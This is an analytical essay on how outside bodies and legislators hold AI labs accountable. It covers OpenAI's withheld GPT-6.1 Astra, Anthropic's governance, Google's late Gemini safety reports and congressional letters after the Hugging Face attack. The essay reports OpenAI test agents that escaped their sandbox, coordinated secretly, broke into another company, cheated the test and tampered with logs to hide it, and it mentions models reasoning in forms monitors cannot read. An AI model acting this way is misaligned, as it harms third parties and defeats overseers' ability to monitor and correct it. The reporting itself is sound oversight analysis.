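An early chance to meet it came in October 2026, when three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired appealed to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), they denied leaking to the press and said they had dealt with outside safety organizations as their jobs required. They warned that unclear rules and sudden dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their account, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for firing them. But a published answer from the committee,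 even one that sided with management, would show that staff can take a safety concern to a body above the executives.

The researchers asked OpenAI, among other things, to keep its September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These assessors could in principle report whether a warning reached the committee and what the committee did about it.

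### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help.

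This is the best public evidence that a safety concern can stop a product at OpenAI. The company gave up a valuable launch and cited specific, unflattering reasons.

The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI's control structure works, because the employee who explained it publicly did not make clear who had made it. The committee or Altman may have ordered it, or the safety staff may have persuaded everyone before it reached either. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. If nobody had talked to the Journal, the public might have known nothing about the model's failings.

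OpenAI also may not have had to choose between safety and profit. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and a bad failure so soon after the attack on Hugging Face would have been expensive. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A harder test would be a model that customers loved, that a rival was about to match, and whose dangers fell mostly on other people. If the committee blocked such a model, and OpenAI published both the standard it had set beforehand and the committee's reasons, outsiders would have good reason to trust the governance structure.

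The New York Times published its report on dismissed staff warnings the day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation. Both accounts can be true, since a company can rush testing and still reject a plainly bad model at the end.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

Anthropic relies on a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a controlling nonprofit. As the company prepared to go public in 2026, it also planned to give its seven co-founders extra voting power. Each owns a modest, roughly equal stake, so ordinary shares would have given them limited influence once public shareholders arrived, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

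Anthropic set out the final arrangement in its filing of October 26, 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. The founders' holding company owns a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and public shareholders get almost no control.

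| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's board | The trust elects a majority |
| Who else has special power | The Safety and Security Committee, over safety and releases | The founders, with 50.1% of most other votes |
| When that control ends | If the nonprofit gives up its special shares | For the founders, once fewer than three have remained in the holding company for 90 days; for the trust, no set date |
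| Who can change the arrangement | The nonprofit's board, after notice to the attorneys general | The trust is open to amendment, in which shareholders have had a role |

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies and the founders' special share counts toward the supermajority, the founders can block such a change but need other shareholders' support to make one. The trust would then be fairly safe from investors unless the founders joined them.

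The founders' vote protects the public only when outside investors push the company to move faster than the founders think wise. It does not help if the founders themselves make the unsafe choice. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and his sister Daniela is the president, so the people with the deciding vote include those whose decisions most need checking. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing any of that voting power. The pledge should reduce the temptation to put money first, but the remaining 20% is still a fortune, and people also race for prestige or because they believe a rival would do worse.

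The directors whom the trust elects could in principle replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, but they might then face the same revolt from staff and investors. They have some protection because the founders could not simply vote them out, but the founders could make it very difficult for them to pass anything else that needs a vote.

The trust's independence would be easiest to see in a conflict. If the trustees replaced a director whom the founders wanted to keep, or if their directors delayed a model that management wanted to sell and explained why, the public would learn that the trust has real power. Routine appointments are much weaker evidence, because trustees who always agree with the founders would make the same appointments. A stock market listing should help a little, because US securities rules require a listed company to announce when a director leaves and,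 if the director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, to describe the disagreement.

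## The 2025 letter from British parliamentarians to Google about safety reports

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, and has no controlling nonprofit or trust like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2025, British parliamentarians wrote to it about a safety commitment rather than its corporate structure, accusing it of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without the safety information it had agreed to publish.

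PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, sent the letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Its volunteers had emailed their own members of Parliament asking them to sign. News reports on August 29, the day it was published, gave the number of signatories as 60, and the online version of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. Of these, 14 are members of the House of Commons, 22, including two bishops, sit in the House of Lords, and 27 belong to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They come from at least ten parties and include Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

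The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. Define "deployment" so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed.
2. Publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
3. State for each release which government agencies and independent outsiders are involved in testing, and exactly when they test.

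### What Google promised in Seoul

The promise dates from May 21, 2024, the first day of an AI summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, welcomed the commitments as a way to establish best practices.

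The three paragraphs that matter for the dispute appear in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the commitments in a database of AI policy documents.

- **Paragraph I:** Companies will assess a model's risks at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system." They should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate."
- **Paragraph VII:** They will "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
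- **Paragraph VIII:** They will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments," take part in assessing the risks of their models.

The companies also affirmed that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. But the commitments set no deadline for a report and don't define "deploying," and nobody has the job of deciding whether a company has complied. The 2023 White House commitments were more definite about reports, since the companies had promised one for each major new public release.

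### From launch to full report

Kavukcuoglu (2025) called the new model "experimental" in Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins." The table draws on Google's documents and on the account of the dispute in TIME, which saw the letter before publication.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | What the public learned about safety |
|---|---|---|
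| March 25 | Released the experimental model on its AI Studio site and to paying users of the Gemini app, then within days to all free users | Nothing about the tests |
| April 16 | Published the first model card, 22 days after release | Scores on automated content checks, but no dangerous-capability results and no mention of outside testers |
| April 28 | Expanded the card to 17 pages | Dangerous-capability results, and the existence of unnamed outside testers |
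| June | Published a full technical report | What outside testers examined and found, but not who they were |
| August 29 | Answered reporters' questions about the letter | The names of three outside testers, and that the UK's AI Security Institute received the model only after release |

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed the model's main safety limitations as refusing too many requests and sounding "preachy" when it refused. The card included dangerous-capability tests among Google's checks but gave no results.

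The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) shows that the March model had reached the company's alert threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. Google sets such thresholds well below the level at which it thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm, and it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level. The March model solved 4 of 12 hacking challenges set at the level of an experienced professional. Google may well have been right that the model was safe enough to release, but for 34 days people outside the company could not know that it had reached the alert threshold.

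*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suspected Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests. He also suggested that Google might have finished the tests but now withheld results until a model's full release. Google's spokesperson had said that the company tested the model before release, and Google wrote in the April model card that its evaluations "were held prior to release." The May version of that sentence omits those words. In the May card, Google also added that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the dangerous levels. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that Google relied partly on the old model's results when it released the new one, and finished testing the new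 one later.

### When an experiment counts as a release

On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google would collect feedback from a limited release, improve the model and publish its model card when it launched the production version.

This argument has some merit. A model can change a lot between its first trial and its final form, and by June Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving 6 of the 12 hard hacking challenges. If a company had to publish a full report before any outsider used a model, it might run fewer small trials, which are a sensible way to find faults.

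But the trial was large. Days before Doshi's explanation, Google had made the model available to hundreds of millions of free users, writing on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap." Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report when the brakes fail.

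OpenAI gave a different reason that spring for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model." The Seoul text offers some support for that argument, since it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But it has no exception for experimental models, and Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model available.

### What Google disclosed about outside testers

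In early April, reporters asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Its spokesperson did not answer that question, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

Google answered in August, once the letter was public. It said that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after March 25, although a reader would naturally take the quoted statement to mean that the British government had checked the model before its public release. Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research,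 Dreadnode and Vaultis. Neither Nolan nor TIME reports an answer about the American institute.

### Which accusations the wording supports

The complaint about government testers is the strongest, because Paragraph VIII explicitly mentions governments and Google did not tell the public for five months whether any had taken part. The words "if at all" allow a company to comply by admitting that none did. Even if, as Google could argue, it owed only a general account of its testing rather than one for each model, that account was incomplete. Its June technical report, also titled *Gemini 2.5*, described its outside testers as including "civil society and commercial organizations" and did not mention governments.

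The signatories also complained that the model card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations. This was fair in April but out of date by August. Google explained in its June report that outside groups had tested the May 6 version for several weeks, without access to its inner workings. They found that its ability to scheme was similar to that of other models, and that its answers on chemical and biological weapons were too general to help an attacker. They did not test the final version. PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, acknowledged that Google had published further reports but objected that none named the testers. The letter does not mention those reports, so a parliamentarian who read only the letter would have thought that Google had published nothing after the first card.

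The late report violates the spirit of the commitments more clearly than their wording. Twenty-two days is a long time when hundreds of millions of people can already use a model, but the companies never agreed to a deadline. PauseAI alleged only that the delay violated the "spirit" of Paragraph I. The letter links the lack of transparency to Paragraph VIII, but Paragraph VII, which allows exceptions, fits a missing report better.

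Google did not break the Seoul commitments by keeping the model from the British institute until after release. Paragraph I calls for outside evaluation only where "appropriate," and the first government testers it mentions are those of a company's "home government," meaning the country of its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, though Britain could arguably count too, because the British government listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind" and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Testing before release was part of an earlier understanding that four major developers agreed to at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. By April 2024, three of them had reportedly not given the institute the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

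### Google's reports on later models

Google's reporting improved, but some of the improvement came before the letter. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated August 1, four weeks before the letter, includes dangerous-capability results. These were more worrying than the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could not yet rule out that Deep Think gave significant help toward biological or chemical weapons, and it added safeguards as a precaution.

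In November 2025 Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, a separate report on severe risks from its next major model. In it, Google committed to dangerous-capability testing for a new frontier model's "first external deployment." This is close to the definition the parliamentarians had asked for, since an experimental model that the public can use has been deployed externally. Outside testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google explained why it thought the final version was not materially more capable. The report still did not name the testers.

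On December 11, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside experts who test its models, including Gemini 3, and announced a larger partnership with the British institute. This partly meets the third request, which was for the names and dates for each release. A general list doesn't show whether a tester had the model before the public did, or for how long.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, calls for involving outside parties "where required or appropriate." The phrase resembles the loosest part of the Seoul text. It does not require Google to say who tested a particular model or when.

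Other developers have disclosed more detail. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, lists nine outside testers for one of Google's rivals, including the British and American government institutes, and the subjects each examined. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks. Such a comparison measures disclosure better than quality, because a company can name nine testers and give them all too little time. But it lets outsiders compare companies on the same question, which a letter to one company cannot do.

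Other companies also fell behind. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's first card, and by the end of August 2025 xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. That choice was reasonable for a small British group, but it means the letter is not evidence that Google was the worst offender.

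### A letter with no committee behind it

The parliamentarians signed the letter as individuals, not as a committee of inquiry that could call Hassabis as a witness or demand the test records. The campaign group PauseAI had chosen the letter's subject and target, and had also protested outside DeepMind's London office over the same complaint. A signatory could want better safety reports without wanting to halt AI development, but Google could more easily treat the letter as part of a campaign than it could questions from a committee.

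Unlike most members of Congress who write to AI companies, the parliamentarians could hold Google to a text it had signed before two governments, the Seoul commitments, and anyone could compare that text with what the company did. The British government had helped to secure the commitments and was better placed than they were to press Google to keep them. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary when the letter appeared, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, however, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

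The letter's requests also differ from those in the American letters. All three concern Google's future policy. The letter sets no deadline and contains no direct question about what had happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The parliamentarians could have asked when each government tester first received the model. Google gave a reporter part of that answer on the day they published their letter.

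## The 2026 letters to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI that summer were therefore asking about damage that had already happened, whereas Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had done no known harm. Five sets of legislators questioned Sam Altman between July 31 and September 10. The information OpenAI published about the attack was far more detailed than what it had told senators in 2024, but it left some of the simplest questions unanswered.

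### From the first escape to the disclosure

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test OpenAI used to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI said it had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. It relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, did some of it.

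Some agents had escaped before, reaching the internet without permission on May 26 during earlier training. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this activity and saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found a message board there too, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

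A second alert came on July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service until it failed. This time responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By the next day agents were on the internet again, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

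Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had taken its data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on July 20, after another alert, and told the public on July 21.

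METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's president later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, while the written report gives the number as "tens of thousands." The two figures may count different runs, but by either count, most of the agents OpenAI launched did not join the attack.

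The agents were trying to cheat. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how OpenAI scored the test. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scoring program did not perform the check on their methods that they were guarding against.

OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring both failed, but the poor communication among its staff is at least as worrying, and a stronger sandbox would not fix it. Two groups of employees had seen agents using a message board before the attack, one in late May and one on June 27. Yet OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company's report as an account of signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. Almost eight weeks passed between the first known escape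 and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

### Five requests and the power behind them

Altman heard from both parties and both chambers, but few of the people writing could do much if he ignored them.

| Date (2026) | Sender | Request | Deadline | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat) | A briefing | None | Chairman and ranking member of a House subcommittee; a subpoena would normally need the full committee's chair |
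| August 10 | Greg Casar, Doris Matsui and 27 other House Democrats | Answers to 23 questions, and public release of the logs | August 24 | None beyond that of any member |
| September 9 | Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Answers to seven questions | September 24 | Signed as an individual senator |
| September 9 | Josh Hawley (Republican) | Answers to 16 questions, and internal documents | October 1 | Chairman of a Senate subcommittee; can hold hearings, but cannot issue a subpoena alone |
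| Reported September 10 | Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately | That of any senator |

Ogles and Ramirez, who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, put no numbered questions to OpenAI in their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. They were concerned that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack while it was happening, and wanted more transparency about testing "to engender public trust." They also raised a problem that most of the other letters did not mention. Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers instead.

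In a closed briefing, OpenAI's engineers could discuss unfixed security holes that they could not describe in a published letter, and subcommittee staff could follow up on a vague answer at once. But the public learns only what the participants choose to repeat, and neither the subcommittee nor OpenAI appears to have published an account of any briefing.

The letter from Casar's group, by contrast, contains many questions in several parts and covers incidents beyond Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). One is an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute revealed on August 4, in which agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with real outside accounts without permission during the institute's own tests.

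The most valuable questions in that letter ask for totals, which only OpenAI has the records to provide. Question 4 asks roughly how many times OpenAI's models had reached the open internet from a training or test environment without authorization. Question 13 asks how often in the past year an internally used model had exceeded its permissions in any way, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed. One attack could be a freak accident, but if there had been fifty smaller escapes, lawmakers would have to conclude that OpenAI could not reliably contain its models.

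Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, but as a Democrat he could not schedule a hearing there. On the same day, Casar, Ramirez and 17 colleagues (2026) asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Casar's office also sent a parallel letter to Anthropic.

By September, outside researchers had also found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal (2026) cited this finding and asked how the company could have missed the posts for weeks. But the researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and cut off access, so he also asked why it had not disclosed that. If OpenAI did not know about the posts, its monitoring was worse than it had admitted, and if it did, its public account was incomplete.

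Blumenthal was also the only one of the five to focus on OpenAI's next product, GPT-6 Astra. The company had released it on September 3 and acknowledged that the model was "less monitorable," meaning that it was harder to tell from its written reasoning what it was doing. He asked why OpenAI would release such a model weeks after its agents had tried to hide their conduct. That is a fair question about priorities, though OpenAI's stricter isolation of Astra could make up for some of the lost visibility. Blumenthal oversimplified when he wrote that OpenAI had given outside investigators data on only one week. The investigators said they had access to data from June 26 to July 13, though they concentrated on the final week.

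Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that Hawley asked for documents as well as answers, including internal communications and the reasoning behind the decisions OpenAI's leaders made before and after the attack. Hawley called it "reckless" to have kept testing after staff detected the agents' behavior, and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, as Mills found. His staff could have used the internal messages to check whether anyone objected on June 27 when the on-call staff let the run continue, which no published report would settle because the company writes it.

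Hawley's letter also carried the clearest legal risk for OpenAI. Because he opened a formal investigation as a subcommittee chairman, a deliberately false reply to him would probably be a crime, unlike one to Casar or Blumenthal. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* saw political weight in the letter too, since most of the congressional pressure until then had come from Democrats. (Ogles, a Republican, had written first, but he had only asked for a briefing.)

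According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get the information they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models themselves. He did not ask OpenAI to explain anything to him. Of the five requests, his comes closest to the expert scrutiny that Onora O'Neill recommends, but OpenAI was free to decline it.

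### The reply of August 31

OpenAI answered Casar on August 31, a week after his deadline. It had published its technical report and a shorter summary on August 26. In his September 2 follow-up, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and said it relied heavily on existing material: the summary, a talk OpenAI had given at a security conference, the investigation by METR and Redwood, and reports by Hugging Face and the developer of the compromised software.

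Referring a legislator to published documents can be a good answer. The technical report, which the summary links to, gives most of the timeline requested in question 1, including the day OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. It also answers the main part of question 12, about why the agents attacked. It addresses part of question 16 as well, since OpenAI wrote that it had told the software's developer about one of the weaknesses on July 6.

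Other answers are harder to find. In question 19, Casar's group quoted Altman's statement on a podcast that OpenAI "paused training" and asked whether that applied to all models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had paused some aspects of training. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that on July 25 it had stopped all training of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. The pause was therefore narrower than a podcast listener might have assumed.

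Question 20 asks whether OpenAI's forthcoming model belonged to the same family as the models in the attack. OpenAI disclosed in the technical report that a different unreleased model had broken into its own systems on July 19, and that this model was "from the same family as our next model, Astra." OpenAI added that Astra had gone through different late-stage training, which shapes much of a model's behavior. The disclosure was important because OpenAI would release Astra eight days later, but a reader could easily have missed it deep in the report.

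Casar listed nine matters that he considered unanswered. The table sets them beside what OpenAI had made public by then.

| What Casar found missing | Original question | What OpenAI had published |
|---|---|---|
| How often its models had reached the internet without permission | 4 | Accounts of several episodes, but no total |
| Reported cases in which someone or something had disconnected monitoring during earlier tests | 8 | Nothing, according to Casar |
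| How OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework | 11 | No answer |
| How often internal models had exceeded their permissions in a year, and whom OpenAI told | 13 | Episodes from May to July, but no total for the year |
| Whether OpenAI had informed law enforcement or any agency | 21 | No agency named |
| The exact task instructions and scoring incentives | 12 | A description of both, without the text |
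| Whether OpenAI had found every unauthorized action | 18 | A review of past model behavior, but no clear answer |
| What became of the credentials and data that the agents took | 1 | A partial account |
| A guarantee against a repeat, and whether work on self-improving AI would continue before one existed | 7 | A list of new safeguards, but no guarantee |

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. No honest company could guarantee that an attack like this would never happen again, so OpenAI could not have satisfied the first half of the last complaint. Casar was also a little hard on OpenAI over the stolen data, since the company had disclosed, for instance, that agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and that its staff had preserved and removed material the agents left on another company's service. He also wrote that OpenAI had let its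 evaluations continue after both early alerts. This is true of the June 27 alert, but on July 5 OpenAI took the affected service down, and the tests resumed two days later.

The missing totals are harder to excuse. OpenAI could have given an approximate number and its own definition of an unauthorized action, though it might reasonably object that the count depends on the definition, since a blocked attempt to open a web page is very different from breaking into another company. The question of whether it had informed law enforcement requires only a yes or no answer.

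Casar's first complaint was that OpenAI had not released the logs to the public, but the company had a good case for withholding them. The logs record in detail how agents broke into real systems, and they may contain credentials and other companies' private data. Most people also could not interpret them. Even the METR and Redwood team, which had about 1,300 full records of individual agents' work, had to use AI models for much of the reading, though it considered them often unreliable. The public would have learned more if OpenAI had given independent experts more access than if it had published the logs.

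### How OpenAI had classified the models

In Question 11, which did not require any logs, Casar's group asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, including the capability level, when it had done so, and who had made the decision. They also asked which safeguards that classification required and whether OpenAI had put them in place before the test began.

The framework ties each level of capability to particular safeguards, so a reader with the answer to question 11 could have compared OpenAI's conduct with its written policy. There are roughly three things the company might have said about the unreleased research model:

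- It had classified the model as high risk before the test. The public could then have checked which safeguards the framework demanded, and whether OpenAI was entitled to turn some of them off for testing.
- It had assigned the model a lower level. The attack would then be evidence that OpenAI had badly underestimated it.
- It had not classified the model at all, because it never intended to release it or had not finished testing it.

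The last of these seems the most likely. OpenAI describes tests like ExploitGym as a way to learn what a model can do and decide what safeguards it needs before release. If OpenAI classifies models at that stage, a model can be at its most dangerous before it has been assigned a level, when its safeguards are reduced and nobody is yet sure what it can do. This answer would be defensible and the most useful to a legislator, because it would show that a company can follow its safety framework and still have an accident like this one.

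The background in question 22 makes the omission more serious. According to Casar's group, OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it lacked robust tests for "long-range autonomy," a model's ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. That month it released a model that it rated high risk for cybersecurity. It did not apply the framework's safeguards against misaligned behavior, on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it could not measure that ability well. In July, OpenAI's agents pursued their own goals for days without human direction.

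OpenAI could have answered most of question 11 in a couple of sentences by giving a level, a date and the name of a committee, none of which would help a hacker or a competitor. It might have left them out for legal reasons. State officials were also looking into the attack, and OpenAI's lawyers may not have wanted the company to put in writing whether it had followed its own rules. Casar could do little except ask again, which he did, with a new deadline of September 15.

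### OpenAI's defense

In response to the senators' inquiries, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said, "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report." He added that the report explained what the company had learned and how it was strengthening its practices.

Both claims are true. The technical report is 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI worked with CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to check its findings, and gave METR and Redwood access to its records within limits it set. It disclosed its part in the attack a day after discovering it. It also published material that a company that only wanted to protect its image would have left out. Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes fragments of the agents' private reasoning, and in one of them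 an agent recognized that its actions were "arguably unauthorized."

OpenAI also promised changes, such as more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring the models' reasoning. It reported that using ChatGPT's setup and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users but less relevant to the danger to companies like Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran its tests without those protections.

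This was a huge improvement on Jason Kwon's short, general reply to five senators in 2024. But little of the improvement was due to the letters, since OpenAI (2026) had already promised a technical report in its July notice about the attack. The legislators added a list of questions that OpenAI had not chosen. Casar's review of that list showed that OpenAI was open about what its agents had done, but much less forthcoming about what its managers had done and how often similar things had happened.

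The Next Web also asked why OpenAI restarted the tests in July, who authorized that, and whether anyone reported the late-May sighting to their superiors. The company could answer these questions without describing any security holes. It wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," and that it was still reviewing how it handles such incidents. OpenAI admitted that something went wrong internally, but a legislator can't tell from this whether tired on-call staff made a poor judgment or executives wanted the results and accepted the risk.

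On September 9, the day Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI, the company was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Under such a rule, the government might have learned of the May 26 escape well before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

### The hearing of September 30

Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30. He invited Altman, who had discussed the attack on a podcast in July, but Altman declined.

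Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, described testimony from five witnesses. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the most direct evidence about the attack. He told senators that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. "Hacking Hugging Face was actually just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal," he said. Most of this was already in the 91-page August report by METR and Redwood, but a Senate hearing reaches many more people.

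Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, addressed Blumenthal's worry about monitoring. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before, and had no reliable way to monitor a model that does so. They could train other models to translate, but he thought that solution "very brittle." If he is right, the problem began before Astra, and senators cannot assume that companies will always be able to reconstruct an attack from the agents' written reasoning, as OpenAI did this time. He recommended independent testing before release and throughout a model's development, which is when the Hugging Face attack took place.

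Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024, warned that companies might soon put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less and less human supervision. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial computer systems, described an attack in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system guided an attacker toward a water utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A person started the attack, so it was misuse rather than an AI agent acting on its own, but many small American utilities lack the staff to monitor their networks for either. The law professor Paul Ohm dealt mainly with liability.

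The senators disagreed about China, but not along party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not set similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but not a halt in development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Gallego, a Democrat, found it implausible that China, which severely restricts the internet, would allow uncontrolled AI agents in its economy.

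Gallego's point is a good answer to the view that Beijing would tolerate rogue agents, but it doesn't quite answer Peters and Ernst, because a government could tightly control agents at home and still develop more capable models as fast as possible. Their argument is mainly against a pause, though. Independent testing and better monitoring would take OpenAI some time and money, but so did the attack, which led it to suspend part of its training and rebuild some of its systems. An American company whose agents can take over its own research computers is also poorly placed to protect its models from Chinese spies.

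The hearing did little to fill the gaps in OpenAI's reply. None of the five witnesses had taken part in the company's decisions in June and July, so none could explain first-hand why it resumed the tests. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that policymakers do not know how many such incidents occur, because companies may never report them. Casar had asked OpenAI for that number seven weeks earlier. The documents Hawley had requested might have helped, but they were not due until October 1, the day after the hearing.

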